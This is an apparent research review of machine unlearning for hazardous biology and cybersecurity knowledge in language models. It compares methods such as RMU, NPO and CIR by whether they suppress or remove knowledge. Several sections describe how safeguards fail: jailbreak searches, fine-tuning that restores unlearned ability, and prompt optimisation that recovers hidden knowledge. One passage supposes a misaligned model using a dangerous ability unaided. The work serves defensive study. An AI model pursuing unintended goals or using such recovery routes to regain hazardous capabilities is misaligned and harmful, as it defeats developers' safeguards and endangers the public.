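# Partial impairment and full removal of dangerous capabilities in language models

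## What impairing and removing a capability mean

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities, without retraining it from scratch. It began as a response to privacy law, which gave people a right to have their data erased even after a model had trained on it. AI safety researchers have since applied it to dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons and software exploitation. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. A jailbreak could not extract knowledge that the model no longer had. Researchers disagree about whether current methods fully remove the knowledge, and about how useful partial removal is.

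In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, a small chat model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where it scored 63.7%. They then applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text, and the score fell to 31.2%. Each question has four options, so the chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the model's score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

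Zephyr may have lost most of the facts, or it may still store nearly all of them, with some damage that keeps them from reaching the output. If we assume, crudely, that the model either has an answer or guesses blindly, it had the answer to about 52% of the questions before RMU and about 8% afterwards. It still has some answers, because pure guessing on a test of this size would almost always score within two or three points of 25%, and Zephyr scored higher. But we can't tell from these scores whether the other answers are gone or just inaccessible.

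The benchmark's creators described the result of unlearning in two ways. In its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge from the model "altogether". It was referring to CUT, the method that RMU replaced. In the paper, Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes only three of the model's layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

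### Weights, training and the two sets of texts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. It converts text to numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, which combine them with the weights to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. The intermediate results are called activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives more probability to the words that come next in its training texts. Each fact is stored as a pattern spread over many weights, which also serve other purposes. For this reason, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models as badly organised for surgical removal.

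Fine-tuning is further, shorter training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning that uses two sets of text. The forget set contains texts whose effect the developer wants to undo, and the retain set contains texts on which performance should stay the same. For biology, Li and colleagues' forget set was the scientific papers that experts had used to write the test questions. For computer security, it was filtered passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. Their retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text.

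The choice of texts affects both how well unlearning works and how much it damages other abilities. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to stop models from reciting particular songs and books. Forget sets assembled by simple text matching often gave weak results. Sets assembled with the evaluation in mind stopped the recitation almost completely, but also damaged the models' performance on material they were not meant to forget. The problem is presumably worse for a dangerous science, because it lacks the clear boundaries of a song.

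### What WMDP contains

The test given to Zephyr is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). WMDP has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The first release had 4,157. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions based on threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model might help. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The dataset cost more than $200,000 to develop.

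The benchmark uses proxy questions because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself help attackers. The questions cover precursors, neighbours or components of dangerous knowledge, at a level between textbook science and weapon instructions. Its writers also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on those was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the proxy questions tracks accuracy on more dangerous ones, at least in biology and for one model.

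According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The claim about low scores is reasonable for a model that never learned the subject, but it needs separate proof for a model that someone has altered to lower its score. The test also has other weaknesses.

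### Suppression, partial impairment and removal

Suppression means that the ability is still stored in the model but does not show in its normal output. Removal means that the information is no longer in the weights, so the model can regain it only by learning it again. Partial impairment means that the model is measurably worse in the dangerous domain but keeps some usable ability there. This term describes performance, whereas the other two describe what the weights hold, so a model that has permanently lost half its facts can get the same score as one that still holds them all but suppresses them incompletely. Residual capability is what a partly impaired model can still do under the best effort to bring the ability out. Relearning is the return of a lost ability after further training, sometimes on unrelated material.

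Partial impairment seems to be the usual outcome. When *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) compared existing methods that edit a model's weights, most left accuracy on the target subject far above chance.

A score near chance does not establish removal either. The method in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects activations while the model runs and lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, with MMLU almost unchanged. It changes no weights, so anyone able to switch the redirection off would have the original model back. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse pattern. Its method cut a small model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%.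 The model became much more likely to refuse but could still pick the right answer from a list about as well as before.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning adds an inhibitor, active in certain contexts, on top of knowledge that remains. Further training would then have to undo only the inhibitor, which would explain why the ability so often comes back. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern well.

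### The model that never saw the material

Researchers usually judge removal by comparing the model with one that was never trained on the material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) formalize this comparison in *Position*. Because training involves chance, training on the data *D* without the forget set *F* yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that exact unlearning costs too much for large language models, so in practice everyone uses approximate unlearning.

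This suits a request to delete one person's records. It suits dangerous knowledge poorly, because nobody can list every text that taught a model the subject, and a model retrained without the listed texts may answer from the others. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the two aims different names. "Untraining" undoes the effect of the listed examples. "Unlearning" treats those examples as a sample and tries to match a model that never trained on any instance of the concept. The results can differ greatly. If the listed texts taught the model nothing that it would not have learned elsewhere, perfect untraining leaves it unchanged, so only unlearning makes sense for dangerous capabilities.

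Developers can also build the comparison model directly through data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI, one of the research groups involved, published 18 of the resulting models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the other 17 were trained on filtered data or received other safety interventions. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can put the missing information back through fine-tuning. Even perfect removal leaves a model able to learn, so Stephen Casper's statement to the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" is too strong if taken literally.

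Other researchers define success by a model's outputs alone, without reference to its weights. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines the ideal model as one whose probability of revealing the target knowledge stays below a small threshold for any query, while its general capability stays about the same. Yoon and colleagues would not call such work "unlearning", and they class WMDP as a test of suppression. Most of the safety literature uses "unlearning" more loosely.

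Because one name covers so many aims, the survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. The removal group includes gradient ascent, which runs the training objective in reverse on the forget set, its many variants, and a technique that subtracts a learned change from the weights. The suppression group includes methods that teach the model to answer "I don't know", alter the prompt, redirect activations or adjust output probabilities. RMU is in this group, although Li and colleagues presented it as a way to remove knowledge.

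Methods meant to remove knowledge do not always remove it. Ren and colleagues review an experiment in which optimised additions to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. They also describe an analysis of activations in models trained on facts about fictitious authors. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the activations for forget-set questions formed a separate cluster, far from those for retained questions and for questions the model had never seen. If the model had lost the material, its activations for the forget-set questions should have resembled those for the unseen ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten text now triggers bad answers, which is another form of suppression. Facts about invented authors differ greatly from virology, but they should be easier to remove because little else in a model depends on them.

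The survey does not treat this as fatal. It argues that a legal duty to delete data may require removal, while controlling harmful knowledge may require only suppressing outputs. It also notes that no theory guarantees removal in a language model and that no conclusive test can verify it.

### Facts, skills and reasoning

So far "knowledge" has stood for everything a model might lose, but losses can differ in kind, as they do among chess players. A player who forgets her openings spends time on the early moves and sometimes picks a worse one, but she can still work out something playable, and an evening with a book repairs much of the loss. Another player remembers the openings but has let his endgame technique slip. He can explain how to win with an extra rook but fails to do it with a minute left on the clock, and he needs practice rather than a book. A third player follows the known moves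 correctly but miscalculates when she reaches a position that no book covers, and overlooks her opponent's reply. A written quiz on openings would detect only the first player's loss.

A language model can lose stored facts, practised skills such as reading unfamiliar program code, or the ability to reason through a problem in the domain, such as finding out why an attempt failed. WMDP mostly tests facts, though part of its cybersecurity section requires the model to interpret code. Zephyr's drop to 31.2% in biology is therefore evidence about its stored facts and provides little evidence about its skills or reasoning.

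The standard of a model that never saw the material also gets weaker as we move from facts to skills to general reasoning. For facts, one can at least imagine a list of the texts to leave out. For skills, Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that were used without permission. After unlearning, the model might fail every question in that collection but keep the general mathematical ability it gained from the solutions, which they call a derived capability. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude broad capabilities such as general reasoning from their definition, since these may arise from many different examples and no natural subset of the data accounts for them.

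A model that can still reason can also make up for missing facts. A commenter replying to O'Brien in an online forum doubted that a model could know chemistry and biology well and fail to generalise to the dangerous parts, and suggested that a model so easily kept ignorant is not very smart. The commenter offered no experiment, but results from small models do have a real limit here, because small models may be poor at working out what they were never taught.

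### Three threat cases

How much any of these losses is worth depends on who would use the ability, and with what access.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and users send prompts over the internet. Some providers also let customers fine-tune the model, but the provider can apply unlearning afterward, just before the model goes into service. Suppression that withstands clever prompting may therefore be enough. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for jailbreaks against another model, Yi-34B. The search jailbroke the original in under 50 steps, but the RMU version still produced only gibberish after 2,500, though they tried just one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity. They also suggest that approved users, such as security professionals, could have access to the unaltered model, so that defenders keep the capability.

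An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Its developer cannot recall it, and an attacker can tamper with its weights and activations directly. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored performance after RMU, and they concluded that the method does not mitigate risks from open models. Because the forget set itself teaches the subject, the experiment cannot show whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights. This hardly matters to the defender, since the protection failed either way. Defenders care about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other means already available to them. If restoring the ability takes more effort than finding the information elsewhere, the model provides little uplift.

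In the remaining case, a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might use a dangerous ability without a human attacker. Partial impairment could protect more here, since there would be no expert to correct the model's mistakes. It could also protect less, because the model might have search tools and a long time to work, and a suppression that holds only in familiar contexts may fail in an untested one. None of the experiments above measured this case.

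Some people think partial impairment is worthwhile, because a model that makes more mistakes in a dangerous domain is less useful to someone misusing it. Others think only full removal is enough, because a determined user can restore a suppressed ability. The most pessimistic view is that neither is enough, because a sufficiently capable model can work out, look up or relearn whatever it lacks.

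## How unlearning methods lower a capability

The value of partial impairment depends partly on what unlearning methods do inside a model. Unlike data filtering, these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Training lowers a loss, which is a number computed from the model's behaviour on a batch of text. For each weight, training computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if the weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Designing an unlearning method is mostly a matter of choosing the loss. Training can make any change to the weights that lowers this loss, including one that hides the knowledge without removing it, and this causes much of the trouble with these methods.

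### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Let x be a piece of text, y the words that follow it in the training data, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to those words. Ordinary training minimises −log p(y | x), which is zero when the model is certain of the right words and grows as their probability falls. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set F:

gradient ascent loss = average over F of log p(y | x)

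Training on a text put the knowledge in, so training backwards on it should roughly take the knowledge out. But the loss used for this has no lowest value. It drops by another 2.3 each time p, the probability the model gives the text, falls tenfold, whether from 50% to 5% or from one in a billion to one in ten billion. Training therefore keeps changing the weights at full strength even after the model can no longer produce the text, and the model uses those same weights for everything else it does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, general performance soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish.

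Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set R, with a weight w that sets how much R counts:

gradient difference loss = average over F of log p(y | x) − w · average over R of log p(y | x)

The added term protects whatever the retain texts exercise, but the first term still has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns invented biographies of 200 authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, both methods came closest at the sixth training step to matching a model that had never seen those authors, and then got much worse. The degree of impairment therefore depends on when the developer stops training. The best stopping point varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern.

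Early results on dangerous knowledge were poor. Li and colleagues applied LLMU, a method based partly on gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B. The model's score fell by only about 4 points on the WMDP biology questions, which test the knowledge to be removed, but by 13 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It comes from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the forget text as the rejected ones. With p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to the same words, and β for a positive constant that the developer chooses:

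NPO loss = (2/β) · average over F of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a weight W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the two methods have the same gradient. With β = 1, W drops to 0.18 once p has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.77 at a hundredth. A large β therefore makes the updates for an example shrink early, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified model that Zhang and colleagues could analyse exactly, gradient ascent moved the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moved them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

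Developers usually combine NPO with a retain term. On the task of forgetting 10% of the authors, this combination was the only method tested that kept most of the model's general performance while giving answers statistically similar to those of a model retrained without those authors. Its wrong answers were fluent sentences in the usual form with false details. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, but raising it further, to 5, made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain text preserves the form of an answer, so that the NPO term can act on the particular facts.

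Unlearning facts about invented authors is a mild test. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, compared methods on a version of WMDP without duplicate questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that began at 65.6% accuracy. Gradient ascent lowered it to 29.2%, gradient difference to 30.5% and NPO to 35.6%. NPO's weakening push would leave more accuracy behind, though differences in tuning could produce the same gap.

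The NPO loss depends only on the output probability p. A neuron that suppresses the answer can lower p as much as erasing the fact would. The gradient weight W then shrinks, and training stops lowering p while the model still stores the fact.

### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO work on the model's output. RMU works on activations partway through the network. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, let h be the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ the activations at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original. Both are long lists of numbers, or vectors. Li and colleagues also draw a random vector u, with entries between 0 and 1 before they rescale it to length 1, and keep it fixed for the whole run. The loss has two parts:

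forget loss = average over tokens in F of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens in R of ‖h − h₀‖²

RMU loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

The double bars with the square denote the squared distance between two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The constant c is the strength of the push, and α is the weight of the retain loss. Training on the forget loss drives the activations on dangerous text towards the same meaningless point, c·u, while the retain loss holds the activations on ordinary text where they were.

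Suppose activations had only two entries, and that on a dangerous token the original model has h₀ = (3, 1). Take u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). Before training, the forget loss is (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58 and the retain loss is zero. Suppose also that dangerous and harmless text share weights, so that a harmless token's activation moves 5% as far as the dangerous token's. If the dangerous token's activation moves a fraction s of the way to the target, the total loss is 58(1 − s)² + α · 58(0.05s)², which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + 0.0025α).

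| Strength c | Retain weight α | Share of distance covered | Dangerous activation ends at | Its length (originally 3.2) | Harmless activation moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 80% | (5.4, 6.6) | 8.5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 25% | (3.75, 2.75) | 4.7 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 100 | 80% | (10.2, 13) | 16.5 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 25% | (5.25, 4.75) | 7.1 | 0.22 |

The setting c determines how far away the target is, and α determines how much of that distance the activation covers. A low c with a high α impairs the capability mildly, while a high c with a low α impairs it severely and does more damage elsewhere. The overlap matters as much as either setting. If the harmless activation moved only 1% as far as the dangerous one, the dangerous one would cover 89% of the distance even with α = 1,200. Part of the original activation also remains in every row. For example, (5.4, 6.6) is one fifth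 of the original activation plus four fifths of the target. A real network is not this linear, but the example shows why RMU can impair a capability to different degrees rather than only leaving it intact or removing it.

The settings that researchers use vary widely. Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B, and c = 300 and α = 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. *REVS* (2024) adapted RMU to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget private data, and tuned c to 1 for social security numbers and 1,000 for email addresses. There is no standard setting, partly because the effect of c depends on how large the activations already are. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), Dang, Pham and colleagues found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, works in most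 layers. It replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the length of the original activation, according to the formulas in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025).

The choice of a random direction has a history of its own. RMU's predecessor, CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the direction contributed nothing: the drop in scores came from making the activations larger. Their scores from 2024, in percent before and after RMU, are now mainly of historical interest, since all three models are old and weak by current standards:

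| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

None of the three earlier methods that Li and colleagues tried for comparison worked nearly as well as RMU. The best of them left Zephyr at 43.8% in biology and lowered its MMLU score by about seven points. With RMU, Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, as it should have, because the forget sets covered only biology and cybersecurity. RMU remains a standard point of comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), for example, uses it as one of the baselines it builds on.

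### Why scrambling reaches reasoning and spares facts

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr by computing the loss at the seventh layer and changing only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers. Most researchers think a model stores its factual knowledge in its MLPs. Every later layer kept its original weights, so any fact stored there remains. On dangerous text, however, those later layers now receive activations with a size and direction that did not occur in training. Dang and colleagues show mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

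Reasoning depends on the same activations. A model works through a problem by writing many tokens, and it computes each one from its activations on all the text so far. If that text belongs to the dangerous domain, the scrambling affects every step, and each bad token becomes part of the input for the next. A multiple-choice question needs only one letter, so scrambling could damage long reasoning in the domain more than it damages a WMDP score, even though the model still reasons normally on other subjects and the facts are still in its weights. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Li and colleagues did not test reasoning within the domain. The mechanism also implies a weakness, because a change that restored normal activations would bring back both the facts and the reasoning.

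Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations, on every layer of the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues took this as a sign that RMU does more than superficially mask the information. But probes only read activations. If the scrambling at layer seven keeps later layers from retrieving a fact, the fact never appears in the activations, and a probe would fail even if the weights still held it.

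Where a loss acts also affects which kind of performance drops. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a loss that directly lowered the score of the correct answer's tokens. The model could no longer produce the answer, but it still recognised it in a list of options. Losses that disrupt activations removed both abilities. A method that acts on outputs may therefore look weaker on a multiple-choice test than on free-form questions.

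### Changing only what is specific to the target

Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning fails because it changes the wrong parts of the model. They computed the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris, and compared them with the changes for other statements. The overlap was 84% with "The capital of Spain is Madrid" and 4% with the original fact stated in Portuguese. Many changes can make "Paris" less likely, such as damaging the model's representation of the word "capital" or its tendency to give an answer after "is", and most of the computed change affected general mechanisms like these. Later training on other capitals would repair the damage and could restore Paris as well, even without mentioning it.

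MUDMAN, an earlier attempt at a more selective method, combined meta-learning, gradient normalization and disruption masking (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, 2025).

Meta-learning here prepares the model for an attacker who retrains it. At intervals, the method copies the model and trains the copy to do well on the forget set, as an attacker would. It then computes the unlearning gradient on the copy and applies it to the main model. Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary unlearning only makes the harmful circuits dormant, after which the gradient no longer acts on them, and that retraining the copy reactivates them so that unlearning can continue to erase them.

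Normalization divides the unlearning gradient by its overall length. Gradients shrink late in a run, and without this step unlearning would slow to a crawl. Disruption masking then compares the unlearning gradient with the retain gradient, weight by weight. Where g is the unlearning gradient for a weight and r is the retain gradient:

update = g if g and r have the same sign, and 0 otherwise

If three weights have unlearning gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, normalization turns these into 0.74, −0.56 and 0.37. Gradients ten times smaller would give the same result. If the retain gradients are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05, the signs disagree for the second weight, so the final updates are 0.74, 0 and 0.37. The method changes a weight only when the same change helps, or at least doesn't hurt, performance on the retain set. It uses a running average of recent retain gradients to avoid depending on one batch.

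If general abilities stay intact, later training has no damage to repair and is less likely to restore the dangerous ability along with them. MUDMAN resisted retraining better than an earlier method called TAR, mostly because of masking. Its other two components helped in most set-ups but not all. The largest model tested had a billion parameters, and Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show whether the method removes a capability or only makes it harder to recover.

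One of their design choices suggests the second. They changed only the first weight matrix of each MLP (and the gating matrix, where there is one), because those weights can switch a neuron off. Once a neuron is off, no gradient reaches its incoming or outgoing weights, so retraining can't easily revive it. But the outgoing weights, which hold what the neuron contributed, remain, so the method makes the capability harder to restore but may not erase it.

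CIR, the later method, filters out shared machinery before it computes any update. The change to an MLP's weights is a product of two vectors, the activations that enter it and the gradient that comes back from its output. Sondej and Yang treat whatever is common across many texts as irrelevant to the target. They find the average activation and its principal components, the directions in which activations vary most from text to text, and subtract them:

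a′ = a − (a · m)m

a″ = a′ − the sum over i of (a′ · vᵢ)vᵢ

Here a is the activation, m is the average direction scaled to length 1, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the principal components. The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If the activation is (10, 1) and the shared direction is (1, 0), removing the shared direction leaves (0, 1), the small part specific to this text. Sondej and Yang remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, using the same procedure for both. They recompute the components after each pass through the forget set.

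CIR works with any unlearning loss, and they pair it with one that they call MLP breaking. With o for an MLP's current output on a forget-set token, o₀ for its original output, and N for the average length of the original outputs:

MLP breaking loss = max(0, o · o₀) / N²

The unlearning loss reaches zero when the new output is perpendicular to the old one. Unlike RMU's loss, it sets no distant target and does not reward inflating the activations. Training stops once the model's loss on ordinary Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%, so this cap on collateral damage also limits how much the capability is impaired. In Sondej and Yang's experiments, later fine-tuning reversed most of the unlearning achieved beyond that cap, but the unlearning achieved within it survived.

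The change should be harder to reverse because an attacker who trains on other texts from the same field exercises the shared directions, which CIR has left alone. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give this argument a mathematical form. If σ² is the variance of activations along some direction, T is the number of steps of later training and k is a constant, then the share of the unlearning that later training undoes along that direction is about

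1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

When later training has undone 90% of the change along a direction with variance 1, it has undone only about 2% along a direction with variance 0.01. The derivation assumes that the network is nearly linear and that the attacker's texts share the forget set's main directions. Xiao and colleagues found that existing methods mostly change the high-variance directions, which are the easiest to restore.

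An outside test also checked CIR's precision. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU alone cut accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 52.8%. With CIR added, the cybersecurity score fell to 28.0% and MMLU fell only to 64.1%.

CIR's scope is narrow, however. Sondej and Yang used 144 biology questions and 203 cybersecurity questions that their model could answer, and wrote three short sentences for each as the forget set. They estimate that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to compile into a dataset that is itself dangerous. They also warn that tendencies such as deception may lie in the common directions that CIR spares. Skills probably do too, since a model reading unfamiliar code uses patterns found throughout its training data, and CIR would spare those patterns.

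### Neurons that mask knowledge

The last section described a hypothesis that unlearning adds an inhibitor on top of knowledge that remains. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for such inhibitors among individual neurons. For each neuron they computed an influence score,

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is now the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the answer to be forgotten, and ∂P/∂h is how fast P changes as h changes. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against it.

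Suppose that before unlearning, one neuron supports an answer with a score of 5. Training could weaken that neuron to 1, which would be erasure. It could also leave that neuron at 5 and shift a neutral neuron to −4, so that the second neuron counts against the answer. The total is 1 either way, so a test of the model's answers would give the same result.

Yang and colleagues used gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and a preference-based method to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about celebrities. All five brought accuracy on the forget set to zero. Most of them increased neurons' negative influence on the answer much more than they reduced positive influence. Training had caused existing neurons to suppress the answer, while the neurons that supported it stayed largely intact. Yang and colleagues call the suppressing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".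 If later training weakens them, the answer can return.

The score multiplies a neuron's activation by a local slope, so it estimates the effect of a small change and may misjudge the effect of removing the neuron. Facts about celebrities are also probably spread more widely through a model than specialist virology, so results for one may not hold for the other. Still, the same pattern appeared under losses that act on outputs and under one that acts on activations, so it is unlikely to be caused by a single method.

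Guo and colleagues describe something similar at the level of whole layers. They argue that unlearning alters a few "cover layers" that filter the output, while the knowledge stays in the other layers. Their evidence is less direct, because they infer this mainly from how readily the knowledge returns. Their account is related to MUDMAN's dormant circuits and NPO's shrinking gradient. Once the answer is suppressed, little gradient reaches the underlying knowledge, so further unlearning has little effect on it.

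Both groups propose remedies. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when the scores of neurons with negative influence change between training steps, so that training has to weaken the supporting neurons instead. Guo and colleagues take the blocks of layers where the forget set produces the largest gradients, put them back into the original model, which has no cover layers, and apply unlearning to them there with everything else frozen. Both methods resisted retraining better than most older methods in each group's own tests.

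The last column of the table below is partly inference.

| Family | What it changes | What it probably leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The output probability of forget-set text, with no limit | Much of the knowledge after an early stop; a broken model after a late one |
| Gradient difference | The same probability, while training on retain text pulls the other way | Neurons that still support the answer, outweighed by others that suppress it |
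| NPO | The same probability, with a push that fades as it falls | Knowledge behind a low output probability, in an amount that depends on β and the retain weight |
| RMU | Activations on dangerous text at one layer, through the weights of three layers | Facts in all the unchanged layers, and reasoning that would work again with normal activations |
| MUDMAN | Weights for which unlearning and retaining agree, mainly those that can switch neurons off | Possibly the outgoing weights of neurons that are now off |
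| CIR | The parts of activations and gradients specific to the listed facts | Facts not on the list, and skills that rely on common patterns |
| Remedies for masking | Neurons or blocks of layers that carry the knowledge, with safeguards against new masks | Whatever the influence scores or gradients fail to locate |

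## The case for partial impairment

All the methods described so far probably leave some of the dangerous ability in the model. Developers might still want to use them, because a damaged ability may be much less useful to an attacker than an intact one. Five arguments support using partial impairment against human misuse, though some are much stronger than others. Misaligned models need to be considered separately, because they would face different obstacles from a human attacker.

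### A project with many steps

Building a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and most of them have to go right. If a model gives somewhat worse help at each step, the chance of completing the whole project could fall a lot, because the losses multiply.

Failure at one step has stopped a weapons programme before. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed to make a weapon from anthrax. According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a key reason was that one member, Seiichi Endo, could not turn a harmless vaccine strain into a dangerous one, although he had the relevant protocols. He lacked tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down. Some tacit knowledge is manual skill, such as how to use a pipette, and a language model can do little to provide it. But a model could supply undocumented adjustments to a protocol or combine knowledge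 that is normally spread over several specialists, and an impaired model would be worse at both.

Novices do get stuck in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The protocols proved considerably harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested, and few participants finished. The trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. But if novices mostly fail even with an intact model, impairing it takes little away from them. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

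An attacker can repeat a failed step, so lower reliability stops a project only if the attacker can't find out what went wrong or lacks the resources to try again. The model's ability to troubleshoot therefore matters more than its recall. An impairment that removes facts but leaves the model good at diagnosing failures would do little to reduce the attacker's chance of completing every step, and a WMDP score would not distinguish it from one that also weakened troubleshooting.

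### Errors that a novice cannot see

A misleading answer may hinder users more than a refusal if they can't recognise that it's wrong, because a refusal at least tells them to look elsewhere. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) suggests that misleading answers can raise users' confidence while wasting their effort, and that this may deter them more in practice than a refusal would. The tasks in that study were all done on a computer, and access to language models often raised novices to expert level or above.

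The suggestion concerns misleading answers in general. It applies to unlearning only if the impaired model makes convincing mistakes. NPO's fluent but false biographies might be convincing, but RMU's gibberish would not be.

A more direct approach is to train the model on false information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP biology forget set in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text radically. They mixed these documents into the last phase of pretraining, hoping to make their filtered models still harder to retrain. They found no compelling improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing, and that rewriting each text separately did not give the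 models a coherent set of false beliefs.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that refer to a chosen claim. By their measures of belief depth, the model often, but not always, came to believe the claim. Implanting particular falsehoods therefore looks feasible, but making a model wrong about a whole field, in ways that only specialists would notice, is a much larger task.

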